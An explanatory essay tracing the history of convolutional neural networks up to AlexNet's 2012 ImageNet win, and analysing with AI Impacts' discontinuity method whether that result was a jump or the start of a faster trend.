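# Incremental or Transformative: What the History of Convolutional Networks Says About the Next Decade of Machine Learning

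## What would count as incremental, and what as transformative?

Three researchers at the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, with a neural network called AlexNet. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up and 25.8% for the previous year's winner.

Forecasters have drawn opposite lessons from AlexNet. One is that progress in machine learning comes in leaps. Yann LeCun, who had developed the same kind of network some twenty years earlier, called the result "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision" after its presentation, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. The other lesson is that even a famous breakthrough can be fairly close to the existing trend. AI Impacts' case study *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*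 estimates that the advance equaled only three to six years of progress at the earlier rate.

AlexNet can be both incremental and transformative. Calling it a "breakthrough" can mean several different claims, and good evidence for one may be poor evidence for another. To tell these claims apart, readers need some background on what AlexNet was and how the ImageNet contest scored it.

### Neural networks and convolution

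A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. To label a photograph, the network takes in the brightness values of the pixels and outputs a probability for each possible label.

Training sets the weights automatically. It starts with random values and runs the network on one labelled example after another. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the last layer, finds which way a small change in each weight would move the output towards the right answer, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. The errors shrink over millions of examples.

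In the simplest network design, every unit in a layer connects to every input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in total, so connecting it to 1,000 units takes about 150 million weights in the first layer alone. The design is also wasteful because a network that has learned to spot an ear in the top left corner must learn separately to spot one in the bottom right, where different weights apply.

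A convolutional network makes use of the fact that an ear looks much the same wherever it is in an image. It does this with filters, which are small blocks of weights. A filter 11 pixels wide and 11 high, with three colour values per pixel, has 363 weights. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds the products into a single number, which is high when the patch resembles the filter's pattern. It then moves the filter along a few pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image, producing a map of where the pattern occurs. AlexNet's first layer has 96 such filters, with 34,848 weights in total, about 4,300 times fewer than the full connection. Later layers slide filters over these maps and so respond to combinations, first edges, then textures, then parts of objects.

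Reusing each filter across the image reduces the number of weights far more than the amount of arithmetic. If each filter moves four pixels at a time, it covers about 3,000 positions, and the 96 filters need some 100 million multiplications per image. Training repeats this kind of calculation for every layer, image and pass through the collection, and also works backwards through the network to adjust the weights. The total number of arithmetic operations is the network's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Comparing networks from different years requires this figure, because a newer network may do better through a better method or merely through more arithmetic.

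### The ImageNet challenge

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring rule, which lets people compare systems from different teams and years. The ImageNet challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017, was the leading benchmark for image recognition. Entrants trained their programs on more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, then labelled new photographs whose correct labels the organisers had withheld.

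*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that each photograph had only one official label because labelling every object in every photograph would have cost too much. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and a program could not determine which one to name. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matches the official label. The organisers also tried a one-guess score, and another that penalised confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three scores ranked the entries in the same order.

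According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. How useful a system is at a given error rate depends on the application. A photo-search service can work acceptably with an error rate that would be lethal in a driverless car.

### Four meanings of "breakthrough"

The easiest claim to check is that a result was a jump on a stated measure. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls such a jump a discontinuity and sizes it by how many years early it came, judging by the earlier trend. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years,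 so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything over ten years as substantial and anything over a hundred as large. Because the method subtracts the years that elapsed, a field that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once has had no discontinuity. First appearances do not count either. The first scooter took the number of scooters from zero to one, which on this method would be infinitely many years of progress, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats such cases separately.

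The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure used and the curve fitted to past data. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, though the evidence was weak. The steamship Great Eastern was some 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts investigated, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. The researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain such jumps, so the share among all technologies is presumably lower.

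No single result can establish a lasting change in the rate of progress, because later results also have to follow a steeper trend. High-temperature superconductors, which carry current without resistance at relatively mild cold, had both a jump and a faster rate. One compound in 1987 was 140 years ahead of trend, and the record temperature, which had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, rose by 5.7 degrees a year from then on. Land speed records show that the rate can change without a large jump. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, the pace went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year, yet no single car was ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records. In its own calculations, AI Impacts generally waits for a second surprising result before it assumes that a faster trend has begun. By that rule, nobody could have known in 2012 whether AlexNet had changed the pace.

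Another claim is that a system can do something useful that no earlier system could. Testing this requires a task with a pass mark, fixed in advance, that older systems miss and the new one meets under working conditions. If the mark is chosen afterwards, anyone can find one that the new system happens to meet. The level at which a system becomes usable for a task is called a capability threshold, and slow progress can cross it as well as fast progress can. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve steadily until, one year, they can reach the next island.

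Finally, an economic effect shows up in prices, output, wages or hours of work. To show that a method caused the effect, a study has to compare firms or industries that use it with similar ones that do not, since a product launch can coincide with a boom it did not cause. Some forecasters reserve "transformative" for effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, with economic growth perhaps ten times faster than before, which is a far higher standard than a new product or even a new industry.

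AI Impacts argues that crossing a capability threshold may not make economic value leap. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second. Gun makers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, and buyers would end up with a much better gun at a much higher price. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well supported it is. The argument also holds only if people can foresee the threshold and know what to spend money on to reach it. The winning ImageNet entries of 2010 and 2011 did not use neural networks, which suggests that most of the field was not spending money to reach the threshold that convolutional networks later crossed.

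So a method can be incremental by one measure and transformative by another. AlexNet could have been only a few years ahead of trend and still have made new products possible.

### How smooth gains can produce a sudden use

A new capability can appear abruptly even when the underlying improvement is gradual. Suppose a task has 50 steps, all of which must go right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p⁵⁰. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to calculate the task length at which the probability of success drops to one half, which is log(0.5)/log(p), rounded up.

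| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step task | Length at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, even though it looks like one of the last small improvements left on a benchmark of single steps.

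Now suppose the error per step starts at 5% and halves every year. Success on the 50-step task rises from 8% to 28%, 53%, 73% and then 86%. A firm that needs an 80% success rate has no use for the system in the first four years and can adopt it in the fifth. The system becomes useful to the firm within a single year, even though the error rate falls at the same pace throughout.

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that one mistake ruins the task. Neither assumption holds exactly for real systems. Errors may cluster. Suppose a system misreads its instructions in 5% of runs and then gets every step wrong, but gets every step right in the other 95%. Its average reliability per step is still 95%, yet it completes the 50-step task 95% of the time instead of 8%. Raising reliability to 99% would then raise success to 99%, with no sudden change. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian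 and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models on chains of linked operations on web services. They found that chains of 20 subtasks succeeded 33 percentage points more often than the success rates on single subtasks would predict under independence. The chains may have been somewhat easier than their length suggests, though, since the median successful run on a clean 20-subtask chain needed only 14 calls.

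Reliability may also decline during a task, which would make long tasks harder than the table implies. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. To look for the cause, Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total while altering the record of the models' earlier answers. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the start, and it fell further as the researchers added mistakes. Earlier mistakes had little effect on models that reason at length before answering.

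A system that notices its own errors can break the other assumption. Most current systems do not manage this. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 69.5% of runs that contained a mistake never recovered to solve the task. There seems to be room for improvement. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record while there was still time to correct it, and in nearly nine out of ten of those cases the agents did not act on it. Better checking could therefore carry a system past a capability threshold even if its reliability on single steps did not improve.

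The combined result of these effects has to be measured, and the answer has already changed once. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the results of METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate of every AI model tested falls as the task proceeds. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. With a falling failure rate, the model succeeds more often on tasks longer than this, and less often on shorter ones, than a constant rate implies. This makes the length of task that a model can complete 99% of the time very uncertain. Two curves that fit the data about equally well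 give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty, so a firm that can accept only one failure in a hundred cannot tell from a time horizon how soon it will have a usable system.

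## How did convolutional networks come to win in 2012?

AlexNet's design goes back to research on how cats see. In 1958 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in a cat's visual cortex and playing the signals over a loudspeaker. They had shown the cat light and dark spots for hours without a response. When they slid another black dot into the projector, the cell "went off like a machine gun", in Hubel's words, quoted in *The life of the cortical column*. The cell was responding to the moving edge of the glass slide, not to the dot.

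*Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes two kinds of cell that Hubel and Wiesel went on to distinguish. A simple cell responds to an edge at a particular angle in one fixed place. A complex cell also responds to an edge at a particular angle, but anywhere within a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that the cells form a hierarchy, in which later stages respond to more complicated shapes and are less sensitive to the shapes' exact position.

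### From the neocognitron to the zip code reader

Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this hierarchy into a computer simulation in *Neocognitron* (1980). The network alternates two kinds of layer. In the first, each sheet of cells acts as a single convolutional filter, detecting the same pattern anywhere in the image. In the next, each cell responds if at least one of a small group of neighbouring detectors does, so a pattern can shift a little without changing the output. After three pairs of layers, a single cell could respond to a whole digit wherever it lay in a 16-by-16 image.

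The neocognitron learned without labels. For each image, the program picked the detectors that responded most strongly, strengthened the connections that had activated them and copied the change to the other cells in the same sheet. After 20 presentations of each digit from 0 to 4, a different cell in the last layer responded to each digit. With all ten digits, the network worked only if Fukushima adjusted its settings carefully and presented the images skilfully. He expected more sheets of cells to solve the problem, but his computer had too little memory to try.

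Learning without labels strengthens whichever filters respond, even if they don't help tell a 3 from an 8. Backpropagation instead adjusts every filter to reduce the error in the network's output. It became popular after a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Alex Waibel combined it with convolution in 1987 to recognise speech, according to *2011* (2021), a history by the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber.

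Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train a convolutional network on images in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989). They took handwritten digits from envelopes in the US mail, shrank each to 16 by 16 pixels and trained a network with 9,760 adjustable weights on 7,291 of them. Training took three days on a workstation, compared with about 90 seconds on a laptop in 2022. The trained network misread 5% of 2,007 new digits.

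The group soon published a smaller version in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues), cut to 2,578 weights by removing those that mattered little. Its error rate was 3.4% on a test that now included 700 printed digits, all of which it read correctly. On handwritten digits alone the error rate was about 4.6%, only slightly better than before. A post office can have people read the doubtful cases, though, and setting aside 9% of the handwritten digits as doubtful cut the error rate on the rest to 1%. The researchers chose the cut-off for "doubtful" using the test digits, so real mail would probably have given a somewhat worse result.

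Banks were using LeCun's technology to process cheques by the mid-1990s. At one point it read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz quoted by Understanding AI. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) found that convolutional networks outperformed every other technique they compared on handwritten digits. But attempts to use neural networks on larger and more complex images went badly, and many researchers moved on.

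### Why most researchers preferred hand-designed features

Most image-recognition programs at the time had two parts. A hand-designed feature extractor turned the image into a list of useful measurements, and a classifier then learned from labelled examples which measurements went with which category. LeCun and Bengio called this the traditional model in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*.

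AlexNet's strongest rivals in 2012 still worked this way. They began by covering a photograph with thousands of small, overlapping patches and describing the edges in each. The usual method, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), is not learned from the photographs. It divides a patch into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions within each cell, giving 128 numbers. Researchers chose these numbers because they change little if the light dims or the object moves slightly.

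The program then condensed thousands of patch descriptions into one list of fixed length, called a Fisher vector. It first sorted patches from many photographs into a few hundred typical kinds, such as a horizontal edge or a spotted texture. For each kind, the Fisher vector records how the patches in a photograph differ from the typical patch, in both their average and their spread. With 256 kinds and each patch description compressed to 64 numbers, a photograph becomes a list of 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers.

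The classifier was often a support vector machine, which treats each photograph as a point in a 32,768-dimensional space and fits a flat boundary to separate one category, such as strawberries, from everything else with the widest possible margin. A program for the ImageNet challenge needed one boundary per category, and its five guesses were the categories with the highest scores. Only this last stage learned from the labels, so if the patch descriptions had discarded a detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, more labelled data could not recover it.

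Researchers had good reasons to prefer this approach. Training a support vector machine has a single best solution, which an algorithm can reliably find, whereas training a neural network may produce poor weights. Support vector machines also worked well on the small datasets then available. Caltech 101, a standard benchmark of the 2000s, had about 9,000 images, few enough for a large neural network to memorise.

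Neural networks also had a reputation for being difficult to use. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that people thought training the networks took "arcane black magic". They also recalled that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those that mentioned support vector machines were more likely to be.

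Fashion was only part of the reason that researchers working on photographs did not switch to convolutional networks. The networks had only a small lead even on handwritten digits, the kind of task that suited them best. Simard and colleagues compared methods on MNIST, a benchmark of such digits. When researchers enlarged the training set with shifted, rotated and skewed copies of the digits, a convolutional network and the best support vector machine both had an error rate of 0.6%. The network reached 0.4%, a lead of 20 digits in 10,000, only when Simard and colleagues added copies with a wavy distortion that imitates an unsteady hand, and they did not try these on the support vector machine.

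### Graphics chips and the contests of 2011 and 2012

Graphics chips, or GPUs, draw video games by doing the same calculation for many pixels at once. Convolutional networks do similar work when they slide a filter across an image. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Kumar Chellapilla, Sidd Puri and Patrice Simard reported a speed-up of 3.1 to 4.1 times from training these networks on a GPU. Most of the speed-up was not due to the chip, since they also got 2.4 to 3.0 times on an ordinary processor by rearranging the arithmetic.

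Much larger gains came after late 2006, when the chip maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform for programming its GPUs to do work other than graphics. In *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*, Scherer, Schulz and Behnke used CUDA to train convolutional networks about a hundred times faster. Hinton's group used it to train a speech-recognition network in 2009. Hinton has said that he told a thousand machine-learning researchers to buy Nvidia cards, then asked the company for a free one, and it refused.

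Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland combined these pieces for images in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011). They trained their networks on gaming cards, including the model later used for AlexNet, which cut one pass through the training images from more than 35 hours to 35 minutes for the largest networks. They used labelled images and ordinary backpropagation from the start, although many researchers believed that deep networks first needed training without labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, their error rate was 19.51%, only slightly better than the previous best of 20.40%.

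The improvement was much greater a few months later. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, trained several networks for each task and averaged their predictions.

| Task | Categories | Image size in pixels | Error rate | Best earlier or rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 29 × 29 | 0.23% | 0.27% |
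| Handwritten Chinese characters | 3,755 | 48 × 48 | 6.5% | 10.01% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 48 × 48 | 0.54% | 1.69% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 32 × 32 | 11.21% | 18.50% |

The Chinese character task had about 939,000 training images, nearly as many as the ImageNet challenge, and almost four times as many categories. Convolutional networks had therefore beaten hand-designed features on a very large labelled collection before AlexNet, though on small images of isolated characters rather than photographs.

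The group also won four contests in a row. The first, in May 2011, was in reading handwritten Chinese, and the second, that August, was in recognising traffic signs. The other two, in 2012, were in tracing structures in images and in finding signs of cancer in large medical images. In the traffic-sign contest, the network's error rate was 0.56%, compared with an average of 1.16% for people and 1.69% for the next-best program.

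Schmidhuber argues that this network, which he calls DanNet, set off the revolution usually credited to AlexNet. He describes AlexNet as similar and considers its distinctive techniques helpful but unnecessary for winning vision contests. In his view, the important step was running known methods quickly on GPUs.

Schmidhuber is right that DanNet came first. Deep convolutional networks trained on GPUs were winning contests more than a year before AlexNet, and the AlexNet paper cited two of his group's papers. But his group did not enter the ImageNet challenge, so nobody knows how its network would have done there. AlexNet's input images had more than twenty times as many pixels as the largest in the table. Coming first also doesn't prove that DanNet caused the change, which depends on which result persuaded other researchers to switch. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the answer.

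### The making of ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, who supplied the photographs, was not working on neural networks. She had built Caltech 101 as a doctoral student and noticed that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied collections. When she became an assistant professor at Princeton in 2007, she wanted a collection that covered every kind of object people commonly encounter, which one estimate put at about 30,000.

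Li's office was next to Christiane Fellbaum's, a linguist who had spent twenty years helping to build WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* (Schwarz, 2025) recounts that Li used WordNet's nouns as the framework for her collection and aimed for about a thousand pictures of each object. Dropping abstract nouns such as "truth" left about 22,000 categories.

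Li planned to find candidate pictures through image search and pay students to check them, but she and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the time to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million pictures in the final collection.

Few colleagues saw the point of ImageNet. A mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far". Olga Russakovsky, who worked on the project as a student, told Schwarz that prestige came from building models and that most people wondered why anyone would find collecting data interesting. In 2009 a conference accepted the ImageNet paper, but only for a poster session.

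Li started the ImageNet challenge in 2010 partly to attract attention. Eleven teams took part in the first year and fewer in the second, when the winning result was only slightly better. She began to wonder whether the dataset was too much for the available algorithms.

### AlexNet, part by part

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network with eight layers of weights, five convolutional followed by three fully connected. Its input is the photograph, scaled and cropped, with only the average pixel values subtracted.

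Most of AlexNet's 60 million weights are in the fully connected layers that follow its convolutional filters. The convolutional layers output 9,216 values, and connecting these to the 4,096 units of the next layer takes about 38 million weights. Each of the middle convolutional layers holds only about 1% of the weights, yet removing any one of them raised the error rate of the network's first guess by about two percentage points.

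Each unit passes its total input through a simple function. Earlier networks generally used a function such as tanh, whose curve flattens when the input is large. Backpropagation relies on the slope of the curve, so the weights hardly change where the curve is nearly flat. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, however large. In the slides for their contest talk, Krizhevsky and colleagues called tanh "very bad (slow to train)".

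The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one graphics card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. Each card held half the filters, and the cards exchanged data only at certain layers. Training went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times and took five to six days.

A network this large can memorise its training photographs instead of learning what the objects look like, a failure known as overfitting. Each label was one of 1,000 and so carried about 10 bits, which means the labels in the whole training set supplied about 12 million bits to determine 60 million weights. One remedy was to make more examples from the same photographs. The program cut a random 224-by-224 square out of each 256-by-256 image, sometimes flipped it left to right, and slightly changed its colours. The crops and flips alone gave 2,048 versions of every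 photograph, though these were much alike.

The other remedy was dropout. For each training example, the program switched off a random half of the units in the first two fully connected layers. A unit therefore could not rely on particular other units and had to learn features that were useful in combination with many different ones. At test time all the units were active, with their outputs halved to compensate.

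| Part of AlexNet | Where it came from | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with backpropagation | LeCun's group, 1989, for images | No figure |
| ReLU | Fukushima, 1969, and others since | Six times faster training of a small network |
| Split across two cards | New layout | 1.2 points lower top-5 error than a network with half as many filters |
| Scaling each output by those of neighbouring filters | Variant of a 2009 method | 1.2 points lower |
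| Overlapping regions when shrinking the filter maps | Small change to standard practice | 0.3 points lower |
| Random crops and mirror images | Standard practice | No figure; overfitting would have forced a much smaller network |
| Dropout | Hinton's group, earlier in 2012 | No figure; "substantial overfitting" without it |
| Averaging five networks | Standard practice | 1.8 points lower |

The new features in AlexNet with a measured effect on top-5 error lowered it by about 2.7 points in total if their effects add up, which they may not. AlexNet's lead was much bigger. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, eight points below the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers. Five networks together reached 16.4%. Adding two that were first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images lowered the error to 15.3%, the figure some accounts give. AlexNet differed most from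 LeCun's 1998 network in size, with 60 million weights instead of 60,000 and only one more layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues also had to write fast GPU code to train it, which they made public.

### What experts believed before and after

Researchers who worked on neural networks were already optimistic. In 2011 Cireşan and colleagues wrote that, "by community consensus", deep hierarchical networks were among the most promising designs for recognising objects. But most computer-vision researchers did not think neural networks could compete with the features they had designed by hand, as Jitendra Malik, a leading figure in the field, recalled in Communications of the ACM in 2017.

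Malik had been one of the sceptics. He remembers telling Hinton that convincing the field would take results on the real-world datasets its researchers used. They regarded MNIST and CIFAR as "toy datasets", which helps explain why the successes of Cireşan and colleagues had changed few minds. Malik likes to think that the conversation was one of the inspirations for AlexNet. He was writing five years later, knowing the outcome, but the test he describes was fair, because researchers could agree on whether Hinton had passed it whatever they thought of neural networks.

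The result surprised even Li, the contest's organiser. She wrote that most people in the field had seen the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". She had planned to skip the workshop in Florence that October because she had a baby at home in California, but made the twenty-hour journey after seeing AlexNet's score.

Malik, who was also at the workshop, writes that everyone was impressed but that people disagreed about how far the result would carry over. Some asked whether the method would also work for locating objects within a picture. Others suspected that the result was fragile and that other groups couldn't repeat it. There was also still no guarantee that training would find a good set of weights.

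Krizhevsky and colleagues had some evidence that the result was not a fluke. On the 2010 contest's test images, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published method. With one more convolutional layer, its top-5 error was 40.9% on a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, compared with a best published figure of 60.9%, although the two teams had split the images differently between training and testing. These tests involved only labelling whole photographs from the same collection, so they did not show whether the method would work on other tasks.

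The three researchers wrote that all their experiments suggested results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". They also expected a preliminary round of training without labels to help, although they had won without one. Many who had been in Florence, both believers and sceptics, went back to their laboratories to test the method themselves. Malik writes that within a year or two other groups had made it work in many settings, including object detection.

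## Was the 2012 result a jump or part of a trend?

By 2015, groups using AlexNet's approach had cut its error rate by more than three quarters. Whether AlexNet itself was a jump depends first on the trend before it. AI Impacts assessed this using the winning top-5 error rates from the first three ImageNet contests, which were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012.

The error fell by 2.4 percentage points in the first year and 9.4 points in the second. At 2.4 points a year, the second drop would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of that trend.

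However, a one-point fall in error does not always represent the same amount of progress. AI Impacts expects going from 50% to 49% to be easier than going from 2% to 1%, so it repeated the calculation on two other scales.

On a logarithmic scale, equal proportional falls in error count as equal progress, so a fall from 50% to 25% counts the same as one from 2% to 1%. The natural logarithm of the error fell by ln(28.2/25.8) = 0.089 in the first year and ln(25.8/16.4) = 0.453 in the second. The second fall equals 5.1 years of progress at the first year's rate, so AlexNet came about four years ahead of that trend.

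The other scale is one divided by the error rate, or the number of photographs a program labels per mistake. This rose from 3.55 to 3.88 and then to 6.10. The second rise was 6.7 times the first, so AlexNet came about six years sooner than the earlier pace would have predicted.

All three results are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, and they would remain so using the 15.3% from AlexNet's other entry, which used extra training photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues exclude such entries when comparing winners across years, so 16.4% is the right figure for the trend.

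The ten-year bar was very hard to reach. AlexNet would have had to make eleven years of progress in one, which means an error of 13.3% on the reciprocal scale or 9.7% on the logarithmic scale. On raw error it was impossible, since even a program that labelled every photograph correctly would have been just under ten years early. Eleven years of progress at 2.4 points a year is 26.4 points, and the error started at 25.8%.

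### A trend with two points

AI Impacts calculates a discontinuity only when there are at least two earlier data points, and the ImageNet challenge had exactly two. AI Impacts acknowledges in its study that the shape of the curve before AlexNet is "entirely ambiguous".

Chance in the choice of test photographs had little effect on the error rates. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the test photographs and recalculated each program's error rate. This gave a 99.9% confidence interval of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up.

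The changes in categories between contests are a bigger worry. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012. The 2011 changes were partly meant to remove categories such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear location within a picture. If the new categories made the 2011 contest one point easier, the real progress that year was 1.4 points instead of 2.4, and AlexNet would have been ten years early on the reciprocal scale.

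Krizhevsky and colleagues also tested AlexNet on the 2010 photographs, which avoids this problem. Its error was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier published method and 28.2% for the 2010 winner. If 25.7% counts as the state of the art in 2011, AlexNet was two and a half to five years ahead of the trend, slightly less than AI Impacts calculated. So the change of categories probably did not hide a much larger jump.

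Hand-designed features may have been nearing their limit, though. The 2012 runner-up, which used them, did slightly worse than the previous year's winner. The Xerox team that won in 2011 got 27.1% in 2012. Other teams were still catching up. A University of Tokyo group went from 44.6% in 2010 to 36.0% in 2011 and then to the 26.2% that took second place. But the best result with hand-designed features had improved by only two points in two years. If that was the trend, they would have taken another 10 to 17 years to match AlexNet.

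| Comparison | Years early, raw error | Years early, logarithm | Years early, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' calculation | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| AlexNet at 15.3% | 3.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| 2011 contest one point easier | 5.7 | 7.6 | 10.1 |
| 2010 photographs throughout | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Best hand-designed features, 2010 to 2012 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 16.9 |

The last row measures how far AlexNet was ahead of its rivals in 2012, whereas AI Impacts measured how surprising the result was to someone who knew only the 2010 and 2011 winners. Both comparisons are reasonable, but only one exceeds the ten-year threshold, so "three to six years" is much less certain than it sounds.

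A longer series of results would help show whether 2012 was a jump or part of a trend. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* mentions an earlier contest, Pascal VOC, which began in 2005. But that contest had only 20 categories and, in 2010, fewer than 20,000 photographs, so its results cannot simply extend the ImageNet trend backwards.

### The pace after 2012

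If AlexNet had been a single step forward, progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards. If the winning error had fallen after 2012 by the same proportion each year as it did from 2010 to 2011, it would have reached about 12.6% in 2015. The actual figure was 3.57%, from a network described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015).

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in points | Fall in log error | Proportional fall | Photographs per mistake |
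|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.09 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.45 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.34 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.1 | 0.57 | 43% | 15.0 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 0.62 | 46% | 28.0 |

From 2012 to 2015 the log error fell by an average of 0.51 a year, slightly more than in 2012 itself. The error was halving about every 16 months. At the earlier rate, halving it would have taken nearly eight years.

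How unusual 2012 looks still depends on the scale. The error rate fell almost twice as many percentage points in 2012 as in any later year, but every later year brought a bigger gain in photographs per mistake. On all three scales, though, each year from 2013 to 2015 brought more progress than 2011 did, so 2012 is best described as the start of a lasting change of pace. That conclusion depends much less on the scale than the size of the 2012 jump does.

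In 2013, log error fell by as much as it would have in almost four years at the pre-AlexNet rate. This was the second surprise in a row after the 2012 result, so forecasters who wanted two before accepting a faster trend did not have to wait until 2015.

Progress slowed in the last two years of the contest. The winning error in 2017 was 2.25%, so the log error fell by only about 0.23 a year over that period. The 2012 result accounts for 18% of the total fall in log error between 2010 and 2017, compared with 14% for an average year.

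The speed-up may have come partly from more people working on the problem. Russakovsky and colleagues count 21 teams in the 2010 to 2012 contests combined, 24 in 2013, and 36 in 2014. Almost all the later teams used convolutional networks. AlexNet may have changed the pace partly by attracting researchers to a method that still had much room for improvement.

The results were also less dramatic on a related task, in which a program had to mark an object's position as well as name it. The winning error fell by 20% in 2012, when AlexNet's team won this task too, then by 13% in 2013 and 15% in 2014. The task began only in 2011, so there is no earlier rate of improvement to compare these figures with.

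In *Performance Trends in AI*, Constantin (2017) compared progress on benchmarks in several fields. Using the negative logarithm of the error, she found roughly linear progress on ImageNet from 2010 to 2016, with a discontinuity in 2012. She had originally concluded that image recognition was slowing down, because raw accuracy on ImageNet rose steeply in 2012 and then began to level off. She withdrew that claim because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten as it gets close, however fast the remaining errors disappear.

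Her correction is right about the slowdown. But the yearly figures fit a change of slope better than a straight line with a single jump, because the log error fell about six times as fast after 2012 as in the year before.

A real slowdown still shows up on a logarithmic scale, so using one does not guarantee a straight line. In a follow-up, Constantin plotted six other image-recognition benchmarks the same way and found upward trends in all but possibly MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best error on MNIST roughly halved in the five years after 1998, to 0.4%, but ten years later it was still above 0.2%.

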